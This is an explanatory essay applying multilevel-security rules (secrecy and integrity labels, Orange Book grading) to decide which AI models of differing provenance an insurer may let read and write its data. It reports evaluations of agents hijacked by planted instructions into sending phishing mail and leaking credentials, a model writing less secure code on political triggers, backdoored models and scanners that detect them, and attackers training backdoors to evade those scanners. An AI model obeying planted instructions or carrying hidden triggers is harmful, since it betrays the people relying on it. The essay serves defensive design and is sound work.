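# Assigning work to AI models of unequal trustworthiness with the rules of multilevel security

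## What multilevel security is and how AI models fit into it

Multilevel security is a set of rules for computers that hold data of different sensitivity and serve users who are not all allowed to see the same data. Armed forces and intelligence services have worked on it since the 1960s, when few organisations could afford a separate computer for each level of classification. *Multilevel security*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, recounts a US Air Force engineer's memory of having to log off from a Confidential machine, walk across a yard, show a pass to an armed guard and log on to a Secret machine, over a dozen times a day. The resulting rules determine which files a program may read and where it may then write. They apply to any program, including a running AI model.

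Organisations that use several AI models have a sorting problem of much the same shape. Take an invented insurer with four of them:

- **Model A** is a closed frontier model, i.e. one of the most capable available, whose maker keeps the weights (the learned parameters) private. The insurer reaches it through a domestic vendor's service, so every prompt travels to the vendor's servers.
- **Model B** comes from a foreign developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download. The insurer runs it on its own servers, which have no connection to the outside.
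- **Model C** has exactly the same weights as B, but the insurer reaches it through the foreign developer's own service.
- **Model D** is small and well documented, and auditors have examined it. It runs on the insurer's own servers.

The insurer also has published policy terms, staff manuals, price tables, claim files containing medical reports, and a ledger from which it pays people. It must decide which models may read each of these and which may write to the ledger. Ranking the models from most to least trusted doesn't settle this, because B can be trusted to keep a medical report confidential but not necessarily to give good advice about it, while A is closer to the opposite.

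### Subjects, objects and labels

The basic terms come from *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), a report for MITRE, a research corporation that worked for the US Air Force. A *subject* is anything that acts. Bell and LaPadula had in mind processes (running programs), which act for the people who start them. An *object* is anything a subject reads or writes. For the insurer, the subjects that matter are running models, and the objects include prompts, claim files, the ledger and the models' answers.

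A label attaches to a run of a program, so two runs of the same program can have different labels. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, gives the example of a person with a Secret clearance who runs the same text editor once as a Secret subject and once as an Unclassified one, with different privileges each time. B and C are a starker case because they have identical weights and differ only in where they run.

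Each label has two parts. The *level* is a rung on a ladder, and the insurer's ladder runs from Public through Internal to Confidential. The *categories* are a set of marks for subject matter, of which the insurer has just one, Medical. Categories express need to know: Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* describes an engineer with a Secret clearance for work on a cryptographic device, who gets no access to Secret files about spy satellites. One label *dominates* another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's categories. With L for the level and K for the set of categories:

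(L₁, K₁) ≥ (L₂, K₂) exactly when L₁ ≥ L₂ and K₁ ⊇ K₂

Three levels and one category allow six labels. The insurer has no use for Public + Medical, since it publishes nobody's medical records, and that leaves five:

```
         Confidential + Medical
           /               \
  Confidential       Internal + Medical
           \               /
               Internal
                  |
                Public
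```

Each label dominates those you can reach from it by following the lines down. Confidential and Internal + Medical sit side by side because neither dominates the other. If reinsurance prices are Confidential and a physiotherapy invoice is Internal + Medical, clearance for one gives no access to the other, and a document that draws on both needs the top label. Real schemes have many more possible labels, most of them unused. Sandhu reports a military example with four levels and eight categories, which allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, of which 21 were in use.

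### No read up, no write down

Write λ(s) for the secrecy label of a subject s and λ(o) for that of an object o. The Bell–LaPadula model, in Sandhu's pared-down version, has two rules:

- **No read up:** s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
- **No write down:** s may write o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

The second rule is often called the "*-property", pronounced "star property". Each rule gives only a necessary condition for access, so ordinary file permissions still apply as well. Both rules are also *mandatory*, meaning that users can't switch them off, even for their own files.

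A model reads whatever enters its context, the text it works from. It writes whenever it produces anything, such as an answer, a file, a message to another model or a command to a software tool. So a run of B at Confidential + Medical may read every object in the diagram but may write only to objects with that label. If the insurer starts B at Internal, it can write to Internal files but can't open a claim file. The label the insurer gives a model is therefore a ceiling, and each run gets a label at or below it.

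The no-read-up rule needs little defence. The no-write-down rule is less obvious, since people with Secret clearances write unclassified memos all the time. Sandhu says the rule applies to programs, not people, and uses an example to explain why. Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick is loyal, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote, and it secretly copies Tom's file and gives Harry permission to read the copy. (Software with a hidden function of this kind is called a *Trojan horse*.) File permissions don't prevent this, because the editor runs with Dick's permissions.

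Now suppose the system uses labels, and Tom and Dick are cleared for Secret while Harry has no clearance. If Dick runs the editor at Secret, any copy it makes is also Secret, so Harry can't read it. If Dick runs it at Unclassified, it can't open Tom's file. Anderson traces the rule partly to the discovery that Trojan horses could attack the Pentagon's World Wide Military Command and Control System. After that discovery, only people with Top Secret clearances could use the system.

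The no-write-down rule suits AI models because it works without any knowledge of what the program is doing. Sandhu's premise is that, without such knowledge, one has to assume that everything a program reads flows into everything it writes. The insurer is in this position with B, because nobody can tell from billions of parameters what B will do with a claim file. Its developer may have trained in some hidden behaviour, training may have produced goals that nobody intended, or a sentence planted in a claimant's email may redirect it (*prompt injection*). The rule gives the same protection in each case, so the insurer doesn't need to find out which one applies.

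*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) takes a less favourable view of the older access control models. It argues that an AI agent, i.e. a model that picks and carries out actions through software tools, "is a subject that writes its own program", whereas sixty years of access control presupposed requests fixed by code that the owner trusts. This criticism seems too strong when applied to Bell–LaPadula, because the "no write down" rule exists precisely because nobody could vouch for the code. But the paper's comparison of successive generations of access control also identifies a narrower, valid problem for label-based models, which is that labels now have to be preserved when a model generates new text or delegates work. When B summarises forty pages of medical history in two sentences, perhaps no phrase of the original remains, but the two sentences still need the original's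 label.

The rules don't restrict the flow of information between subjects with the same label, so if Harry had held a Secret clearance too, his editor would have got him the file. They also cover only channels designed for communication. A Secret program can signal to an Unclassified one in other ways, for example by taking up memory in a pattern the other can detect. Sandhu puts the capacity of such *covert channels* at up to several million bits per second on systems where nobody has tried to reduce it.

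### Which label an answer carries

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives the general theory behind these rules. It starts from a relation A → B, meaning that information in class A may flow into class B (that is, B dominates A), and an operator ⊕ that gives the class of anything computed from A and B together. Denning argued that four properties either follow from the meaning of information flow or can be assumed without loss of generality. First, there are finitely many classes. Second, flow is a partial order: every class may flow to itself, A → B and B → C imply A → C, and two classes that may flow into each other are the same class. Third, there is a lowest class. Fourth, A ⊕ B is the lowest class into which both A and B may flow. A structure with these properties is a *lattice*, in which any two classes have a unique lowest class above both and a unique highest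 class below both. In the insurer's diagram, Confidential ⊕ (Internal + Medical) = Confidential + Medical.

Anything a model writes after reading objects with labels a₁ to aₙ must therefore carry at least the label a₁ ⊕ … ⊕ aₙ, whatever the model did with them. Denning also pointed out that information can flow without being copied. Suppose b is not zero and a program reaches the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the program never changed b. In the same way, a model that reads a psychiatric report and answers only "refer" reveals something about the report. Its answer keeps the report's label until someone with the authority to lower the label does so, which is called *declassification*.

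### Integrity: the same rules upside down

The "no write down" rule lets an Unclassified program write to a Secret file, a side effect that Sandhu calls curious. The secrecy rules alone would let C overwrite a claim file that it has no right to read, which would ruin the file without revealing its contents.

Ken Biba's answer, in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), was a second kind of label. A secrecy label reflects the damage from disclosure. An *integrity label*, written ω, reflects the damage from sabotage, and for a subject it marks how much reliance its output deserves. The insurer uses two integrity levels, High and Low. Biba's *strict* version mirrors Bell–LaPadula:

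- **No read down:** s may read o only if ω(s) ≤ ω(o).
- **No write up:** s may write o only if ω(s) ≥ ω(o).

Anderson illustrates the idea with a heart monitor. Ordinary users need to read its calibration data, but only a technician should be able to change it. Suppose that at the insurer, D runs at High and prepares entries for the payments ledger. A claimant's email is Low, since anyone can write anything in an email. Under the strict version, D can't open the email, so D stays at High.

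The *low-water mark* version lets D open the email and then lowers D's own level:

ω′(s) = min(ω(s), ω(o))

D is now at Low for the rest of the run. It can draft a reply to the claimant, but it can no longer write to the ledger.

MITRE's report found faults in both. The strict version puts many objects out of reach. The low-water mark has "rather disagreeable behavior" because a subject can lose access to something it needs halfway through a job and can regain it only by restarting. This problem matters less for a language model than it did for the shared mainframes Biba had in mind. Restarting a model means clearing its context and beginning again, which is easy as long as nothing contaminated carries over in stored memory.

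*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which every input channel has a fixed integrity rank. When a higher-ranked step reads lower-ranked content, the result takes the lower rank. In one configuration, the system permits an action when the user requests it directly but refuses the same action when the request appears in text the user pasted in.

According to a Purdue University lecture on Biba's models, the low-water mark assumes that subjects may pick up contamination from what they read but introduce no unreliable information themselves. Language models break this assumption because they can make things up even when their sources are flawless. The fix is to start each model at a level that reflects its own reliability, so that a run of B begins at Low and stays there however good its documents are.

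Biba also described a looser *ring* version, in which levels stay fixed and a subject may read anything but may write only at or below its own level. Windows has worked roughly this way since Vista. It marks files as Low, Medium, High or System and blocks writing upwards, but Microsoft dropped the ban on reading down. The ring version relies on the subject to check what it reads, so a language model would have to recognise planted instructions itself, which it may not be able to do.

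### Trusted and trustworthy

In security engineering, a *trusted* component is one whose failure could break the security policy. The term misleads most newcomers because it describes the component's role in the design, not whether it deserves to be relied on. A component that deserves that reliance is called *trustworthy*. A component can easily be one without the other, and many security failures start with a trusted component that isn't trustworthy.

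Designers therefore try to keep the trusted part small. The classic way to do this is with a *reference monitor*, a component that decides whether to allow each access by each subject. MITRE lists three requirements for it: no access bypasses it, nobody can tamper with it, and its designers can prove that it enforces the policy. A large neural network could hardly meet the third requirement, so it makes sense to put the model outside the monitor, as one of the subjects it checks.

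In this vocabulary, the insurer trusts the isolation of the servers and the software that checks labels to keep its most sensitive files secret. It doesn't trust B with those secrets, even though B reads the files. If both protections work, the files will stay inside even if B is malicious. The insurer can check what it sends to A, but it can't control what happens on the vendor's servers afterwards, so it trusts the vendor with every prompt, whether or not the vendor deserves it. Whenever the insurer acts on a model's answer without checking it, it also trusts that model's output.

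### Why each model needs two labels

Provisional labels for the four models might look like this:

| Model | Where it runs | Highest secrecy label | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: closed frontier model | Domestic vendor's servers | Internal | High |
| B: foreign open weights | Insurer's isolated servers | Confidential + Medical | Low |
| C: same weights as B | Foreign developer's servers | Public | Low |
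| D: small audited model | Insurer's own servers | Confidential + Medical | High |

Biba expected people's secrecy and integrity labels to go together, because someone who can keep a secret is unlikely to be a saboteur. "Human behavior cannot be so neatly divided," Biba wrote. For AI models, the two labels can be separated fairly neatly because they depend on different facts. The secrecy label depends mostly on where the model runs and what it can reach. The integrity label depends on who made the model, how they made it, and how well it has done in tests. For example, moving B's weights to the foreign developer's servers turns B into C. The secrecy label drops from the top of the diagram to the bottom, and the integrity label stays the same.

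A single label for both purposes fails for a formal reason as well. Reading would require the model's label to be at least as high as the file's, for secrecy, and at most as high, for integrity. The two would have to be equal, and the same goes for writing. As Sandhu notes, no information could then pass between levels at all. With separate labels the combined rules are:

- s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o) and ω(s) ≤ ω(o).
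- s may write o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o) and ω(s) ≥ ω(o).

Mathematically, the two ladders still form one lattice. If the integrity ladder is turned upside down, so that Low is at the top, permitted flows run upwards on both. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses this construction for AI agents, with reliable public data at the bottom and unreliable secret data at the top. (It calls the reliable data "trusted", in the everyday sense of the word.) *SPA* (2026) explains how the resulting system, FIDES, applies the construction. The context of the planner, the model that chooses the next step, carries a pair of labels combined from everything the planner has seen, and the system checks each tool call against that pair.

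Some designs protect only secrecy. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, adopts Bell–LaPadula as its main axis because its intended users mostly worry about leaks of data such as health records, and it leaves Biba's rules for later. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* (2026) sorts models into four tiers. From lowest to highest, they are free or "geopolitically untrusted" services, ordinary commercial services, models hosted in an approved jurisdiction, and models on dedicated or on-premise hardware. These tiers are a reasonable guide to where a sensitive prompt may go, but they would put B and D together at the top, and an insurer that took the tier as a measure of reliability would let B write to the ledger.

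The combined rules allow each of the four models different work. Suppose the insurer's claim files and ledger are both Confidential + Medical and High. B may read a claim file and write a summary into a drafts folder at Confidential + Medical and Low, but it may not write to the ledger. A may not read the claim file, but it may write the standard letters that every claims handler uses, which are Internal and High. C may work on the published policy terms and send its answers to a Low folder. D passes every test, but it is also the smallest of the four models, so the work that most needs a capable model may go to the least capable one.

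These results are only as reliable as the levels in the table. According to MITRE's report, strict integrity's guarantee holds only to the extent that the levels are "properly assigned". So far the insurer has only asserted that A's output deserves a High and B's a Low.

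## Deciding how far each model can be trusted

To back up its labels, the insurer can work through five steps for each model:

1. Record the model's *provenance*: who trained it and on what, which earlier model they started from, and whose hands it has passed through since.
2. Record where the model runs, who can read its prompts, what it can connect to and who can swap it for a new version.
3. Collect test results, along with the exact version and settings that the testers used.
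4. List what the tests can't exclude.
5. Assign a secrecy label and an integrity label separately, each on the evidence relevant to it.

The integrity label is harder to set because the insurer has to decide how much evidence is enough. The US military faced a similar question about operating systems in the 1980s and answered it partly with a table of numbers.

### How the Orange Book graded evidence

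The US Department of Defense (1985) graded computer systems in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book. (The letters of its classes have nothing to do with the insurer's models.)

| Class | What a system needs |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing: evaluators examined it and it failed the higher classes |
| C1 | Users can protect their own files from each other |
| C2 | Individual logins and an audit log, so that each user is accountable |
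| B1 | Labels on data, and mandatory rules that use them |
| B2 | A formal policy model, rules that cover every subject and object, and measures against covert channels |
| B3 | A full reference monitor, small enough to analyse and test |
| A1 | The same features as B3, plus formal verification of the design |

The step from B3 to A1 adds no security features, only better evidence that the existing ones work. The Orange Book calls this evidence *assurance*. In division C and the lower part of division B, evaluators relied mostly on testing for assurance. In the higher classes, they relied more on analysing the system's design. Nobody can yet verify a large language model that way, so even excellent test scores provide only the kind of evidence that supported the lower classes.

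The classes grade the system that enforces the rules, not the programs that run on it, so this matters less than it might seem. According to the Department of Defense, most components of products at the top of the range can be completely untrusted. The insurer therefore needs good evidence about the isolation and the label-checking software around the model, not an A1 model.

A good rating also wasn't enough to permit a product's use. Evaluators rated a product in general, and officials then had to approve each system separately for its site and purpose. Similarly, a model's benchmark results help determine its label but don't settle it.

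### The risk index

The Orange Book left open which class a given system needed. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985) settled this with a *risk index*, which measures the gap between the most sensitive data on a system and the least cleared person who uses it. Both get a rating:

| Rating | Least cleared user (Rmin) | Most sensitive data (Rmax) |
|---|---|---|
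| 0 | No clearance | Unclassified |
| 1 | Authorised for sensitive unclassified data | Sensitive but unclassified |
| 2 | Confidential | Confidential, or sensitive unclassified with categories |
| 3 | Secret | Secret, or Confidential with categories |
| 4 | Top Secret, ordinary background check | Secret with categories, at most one of which contains Secret data |
| 5 | Top Secret, special background check | Top Secret, or Secret with two or more categories that contain Secret data |
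| 6 | Authorised for one category | Top Secret with categories, at most one of which contains Secret or Top Secret data |
| 7 | Authorised for several categories | Top Secret with two or more categories that contain Secret or Top Secret data |

Plain Top Secret data is two steps above plain Secret data because its loss would cause "exceptionally grave" damage to national security, where the loss of Secret data would cause "serious" damage. The index is then:

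risk index = Rmax − Rmin, if Rmin < Rmax

Otherwise it is 1 if the system holds a category that some users may not see, and 0 if it doesn't. (The Center made one exception: either kind of Top Secret clearance is enough for plain Top Secret data.) The index determines the lowest acceptable class:

| Risk index | Open environment | Closed environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C2, or no minimum if every user may see everything | Same |
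| 1 | B1 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 | B2 |
| 3 | B3 | B2 |
| 4 | A1 | B3 |
| 5 to 7 | Beyond the technology of 1985 | Beyond the technology of 1985 |

For example, if everyone has at least a Secret clearance and the system holds plain Top Secret data, the index is 5 − 3 = 2, and the system must be at least class B2. If some users have no clearance, the index is 5, and no computer of the time was good enough on its own. (The Center published a companion volume on the same day that differs slightly here. It allows class A1 at index 5 in a closed environment.)

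The companion volume, the DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985), explains who counts as a user. Suppose a system holds Secret data and all its users have at least Confidential clearances. The index is 1. If the system prints a report that it marks unclassified, and someone forwards the report without review to people who lack clearances, those people become indirect users and the index rises to 3. By the same reasoning, a claimant who receives an unchecked letter written by a model is a user of the insurer's system, with a rating of 0.

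An environment is *closed* if the developers of its application programs have clearances that make it reasonable to presume they planted nothing malicious, and if nobody can add anything malicious later. Otherwise it is *open*, as most environments were. The Center judged programs by their developers' clearances because there were few other ways to find out what a program might do. A program of doubtful origin was still allowed on the system, but the protection around it had to be stronger.

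The formula contains only clearances and sensitivity, so it can help the insurer with secrecy labels but hardly with integrity labels. Recent proposals for AI focus more on producing evidence than on grading it. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that two committees of the US House of Representatives want a standard for model provenance, a bill of materials for AI systems and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. In *AI Integrity*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asks for voluntary government security frameworks and better methods for securing developers' infrastructure, auditing training data and finished models, and blocking bad behaviour in use. The committees' proposals would help the insurer most with B, whose history it knows least about. IAPS's proposals also cover domestic models, including those,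 like A, that outsiders can't inspect. Under either set of proposals, someone would still have to decide how much evidence a given task requires.

### Does origin predict who falls for planted instructions?

Evaluators have more tools now than in 1985 for finding out what a program might do, so they can check how well provenance predicts behaviour. Much of the public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models at NIST, the US standards institute. Its tests include some for *agent hijacking*, which is prompt injection aimed at AI agents.

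NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four US models. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on US frontier models. They sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials, all in a simulated environment. NIST's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, which could be, for example, 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%. Tests of three models from one developer are weak support for the US Commerce Secretary's claim that the evaluation proves relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

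CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers another Chinese open-weight model. The testers put each model they tested in a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents. They gave the attacker four possible aims and three places to hide instructions. For each model and each combination of aim and hiding place, they used one set of scenarios to find the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then measured that attack's success on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

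CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. It ran this search five times per model, testing only one attack goal and one place to hide the attack. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. A buyer who had judged GLM-5.2 by the DeepSeek result would therefore have expected it to do much worse, and one who had looked only at the public attacks would have overrated it.

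Even the remaining gap is hard to attribute to nationality. The better-performing models were closed as well as American. CAISI also tested them with their public services' safeguards on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, so some of the gap may come from filters around the US models. CAISI warns that results could differ on Z.ai's own service. For the insurer, such a test would therefore be good evidence about B and weaker evidence about C.

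No model in these comparisons is safe to expose to hostile text. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Every model was hijacked at least once. Some were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models weren't always more robust. Attacks that worked on robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. So the insurer can't infer D's resistance from its size, and it should assume that an attack that defeats A may also defeat D. A High integrity label has to mean that a model is reliable only until it reads something unreliable, as it does under the low-water mark.

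### Insecure code for Tibet

The US security company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant details in a request can make a model's work worse, a problem that can arise without an attacker. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent each of the 6,050 prompts to each model five times, for 30,250 trials per model. Another language model graded the security of the code. A person also graded 85 of the answers, and this check showed that the grading model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

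DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt didn't describe the customer, and in 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a 43% increase (CrowdStrike says almost 50%). Each description had 250 trials, so 27.2% would be 68 insecure programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Part of that gap could be luck, because there were 121 descriptions to choose from. The overall pattern is more convincing, since code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted.

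CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the effect, but it thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Its tentative explanation is *emergent misalignment*, in which training for one narrow purpose has unintended effects elsewhere. Training R1 to respect Chinese content rules may have taught it negative associations with certain names, which then made its code less secure. The insurer can set an integrity label without knowing the cause, because the code is just as insecure either way. But the cause affects what else to expect from R1, since a deliberate saboteur would probably have picked triggers that are harder to guess.

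The researchers ran R1's raw weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app can't have caused the effect, and a company that hosts the weights itself would still get it. They also found the effect, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. A provenance record that covered only the base model would list this smaller model as American.

I think this study is the best evidence that a model's origin matters, though not as a substitute for testing. A normal coding benchmark wouldn't mention Tibet. CrowdStrike knew to try it because of where the model came from, but still needed tests to find out how the model would respond. It admits that political triggers were fairly easy to anticipate. The insurer could similarly test B with pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's birthplace or employer. CrowdStrike recommends testing a model in the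 setting where it will work instead of relying on generic benchmarks.

### What scanners can find in open weights

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a certain trigger appears in its input. If someone chose the trigger to be hard to guess, ordinary tests will almost never set it off.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for triggers without knowing them in advance. It relies on three regularities. First, backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and testers can get them to reproduce fragments by prompting them with the special markers of their chat format. Second, when a trigger is present, the model's attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its answers become much less varied. Third, partial or garbled versions of a trigger often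 work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce the changes in attention and answers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner therefore missed 12% of the backdoored models, and with only 13 clean ones, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). If one in a hundred downloadable models had a backdoor of this type, a clean scan would lower the probability that a given model has one from 1% to about 0.12%.

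That reduction is useful, but it applies only to backdoors and models like those in the test. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. The scanner also works less well when the hidden behaviour varies. It reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares the suspect model with a second model assumed to be clean. The researchers train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly don't include the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the clean model learns only the suspect's normal behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of other prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models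 differ. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 for a backdoor triggered by obsessive love of Harry Potter, against 0.18 for a random order. For a "sleeper agent" triggered by a literal code word, it scored 0.40 against 0.17.

The method can also pick up political censorship, which doesn't have to come from a backdoor. But it produces a list that a person has to read and judge, and it needs prompts fairly close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues also found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own, which is a problem for Microsoft's scanner because the scanner relies on it.

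An attacker can train a model to evade a known detector. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger from the weights alone, without running the model, in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty designed to hide the trigger. Traces of the trigger remained in the weights, but the overall ranking no longer put it first. Detection held up better against the one evasion strategy that Haselhorst and colleagues tried, which couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it.

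The insurer's list of what tests can't exclude should therefore include backdoors whose makers knew about the scanners. It should also include what IAPS calls *secret loyalties*, where a model works towards someone else's goals all the time. These need no trigger, so a trigger scanner can't detect them. IAPS accepts that certainty about a model's integrity may never be possible.

All three methods need the model's weights, so the insurer can scan B and D but not A. Only A's maker can check it, which is awkward because A has the better reputation.

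### The case for going by country, and the case against

In November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report that treats Chinese origin as a risk in itself. They cite the precedent of Huawei and ZTE network equipment. Another House committee warned about it in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to provide $5 billion to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be even harder to remove, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They also argue that a model reflects its developers' priorities, and that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing. They warn that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

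Some official rules already restrict models based on their origin. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

Only some of the chairmen's evidence is relevant to a company like the insurer. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the evidence they cite that the risks are growing. They cite research showing that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt touches on politically sensitive topics, which is relevant to integrity. They also note that someone could cut the refusal rate of a new model by the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. That is alarming because of what criminals could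 do with the model, but it has no bearing on whether B summarises a contract correctly.

A model's origin is also harder to determine than the argument assumes. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) covers a warning from three US agencies that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) from US frontier models since 2024. If so, part of what those companies' models do comes from American ones. People other than the developer can also tamper with a model. IAPS describes how a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" put malicious text in public code repositories, which DeepSeek then used as training data, creating a backdoor in R1 that let users bypass its safety rules. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government was involved, and the same method could work on an American model.

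*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries, and that any one participant could introduce a backdoor. But open weights also allow more outside research and testing. The insurer can reduce the risk from middlemen by downloading B directly from its developer and checking that the files match the published originals. It can then test B for as long as it likes.

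The main weakness of a rule based on country is that it puts B and C in the same category, although only C sends the insurer's prompts abroad.

The chairmen have a stronger case on integrity. Tests are weakest against hidden behaviour that someone planted on purpose, so the insurer has little to go on except who had the opportunity and motive to plant it. I think the 1985 approach is right here, which is to presume that the program may be malicious, strengthen the protection around it, and not rely on its output unchecked. An outright ban may make sense for a government that can't count on every agency to isolate its servers properly, but the insurer has only one installation to check.

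### Labels for the four models

| Model | Secrecy label | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| A: closed frontier model, domestic vendor's service | Internal | High |
| B: foreign open weights, insurer's isolated servers | Confidential | Low |
| C: same weights as B, foreign developer's service | Public | Low |
| D: small audited model, insurer's own servers | Confidential + Medical | High |

A stays at Internal because the insurer has to trust the vendor with every prompt, and only a contract protects it. The High integrity label assumes that the insurer's own tests of A agree with CAISI's results for closed US models. Even if they do, this label is the least certain judgment in the table, because nobody outside the maker can scan A's weights. The label therefore rests partly on the maker's reputation, which again means using provenance in place of evidence.

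B has lost the Medical category it had in the provisional table. The reason is the risk index, if the military scale is used as an analogy. Financial and privacy data were among the Pentagon's examples of "sensitive but unclassified", so the insurer's Confidential files get a 1. Claimants, who may receive letters that nobody has checked, get a 0. The index for these files is therefore 1, and label-checking software comparable to class B1 is enough. Medical files would get a 2 because they have a category, but the Center allowed higher ratings for highly sensitive categories, and the insurer chooses 3, which makes the index 3. The insurer can't presume that B's developer acted in good faith, so B's environment is open and needs class B3. Auditors have examined D's training records and the insurer controls every change to D, so D's environment is closed and needs only class B2.

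Suppose an outside assessor finds that the insurer's software is roughly comparable to class B2. D may then read medical files, and B may not. B misses by one point and would qualify if medical files were rated 2. The insurer prefers to be cautious because it can't take back a leaked medical record.

Clean scans, good results against tailored attacks and a long record of accurate work on the insurer's own files could justify raising B's integrity label from Low, whatever its nationality. With only two integrity levels, though, B would have to be reliable enough to write to the payments ledger, not just better than other open-weight models. C keeps both of its labels from the provisional table.

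D is labeled High because of the audit and because its work is narrow enough to test thoroughly. D still needs its own hijacking test.

Each label applies to one version of a model running in one place. The files behind B and D stay the same until the insurer replaces them, but the companies that run A and C can change those models at any time, perhaps without telling anyone. The insurer should therefore repeat its tests of A on a schedule and treat any announced update as a new model, with a Low integrity label until it has the test results.

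## Labelling data, tools and stored memory

Every rule for reading or writing compares the model's label with the object's. The insurer has labels for its four models but for only a few example files. It needs them for everything a model can read, write or trigger.

### What needs a label and who assigns it

| What | Where its label comes from |
|---|---|
| Documents | The owner, or the folder's access list |
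| Incoming messages | The mail system, based on the sender |
| Tool results | The insurer, tool by tool |
| Tool actions | The insurer, as a limit on what may go in and who may receive it |
| The context of a conversation | Software, from everything in the context |
| Long-term memory | Software, at the moment a model writes it |
| Weights of a model tuned on the insurer's files | The files used for tuning |

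Documents are the easiest to label. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a design for stopping AI agents from leaking personal data, lets people register data about themselves by hand or has software infer the label from existing access lists. For the insurer, folder permissions are a reasonable first draft of the labels, though any mistakes in the permissions will carry over.

Tools are harder to label because outsiders often write them. Many reach models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. An MCP tool can carry four yes-or-no marks: whether it only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches the outside world. If a tool is unmarked, software should assume the worst about each. But the marks are only hints, according to the standard's blog (Model Context Protocol,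 2026), since a server can describe a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. So the insurer has to label C's answers Low itself, even if the foreign developer's server marks them as reliable.

A proposal to add trust and sensitivity marks to MCP was still a draft in March 2026. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post from June 2026, puts full secrecy and integrity labels in an existing MCP metadata field, and software that doesn't know about labels can ignore them. GitHub's MCP server can now attach these labels to its results, and an experimental setting in GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, uses them.

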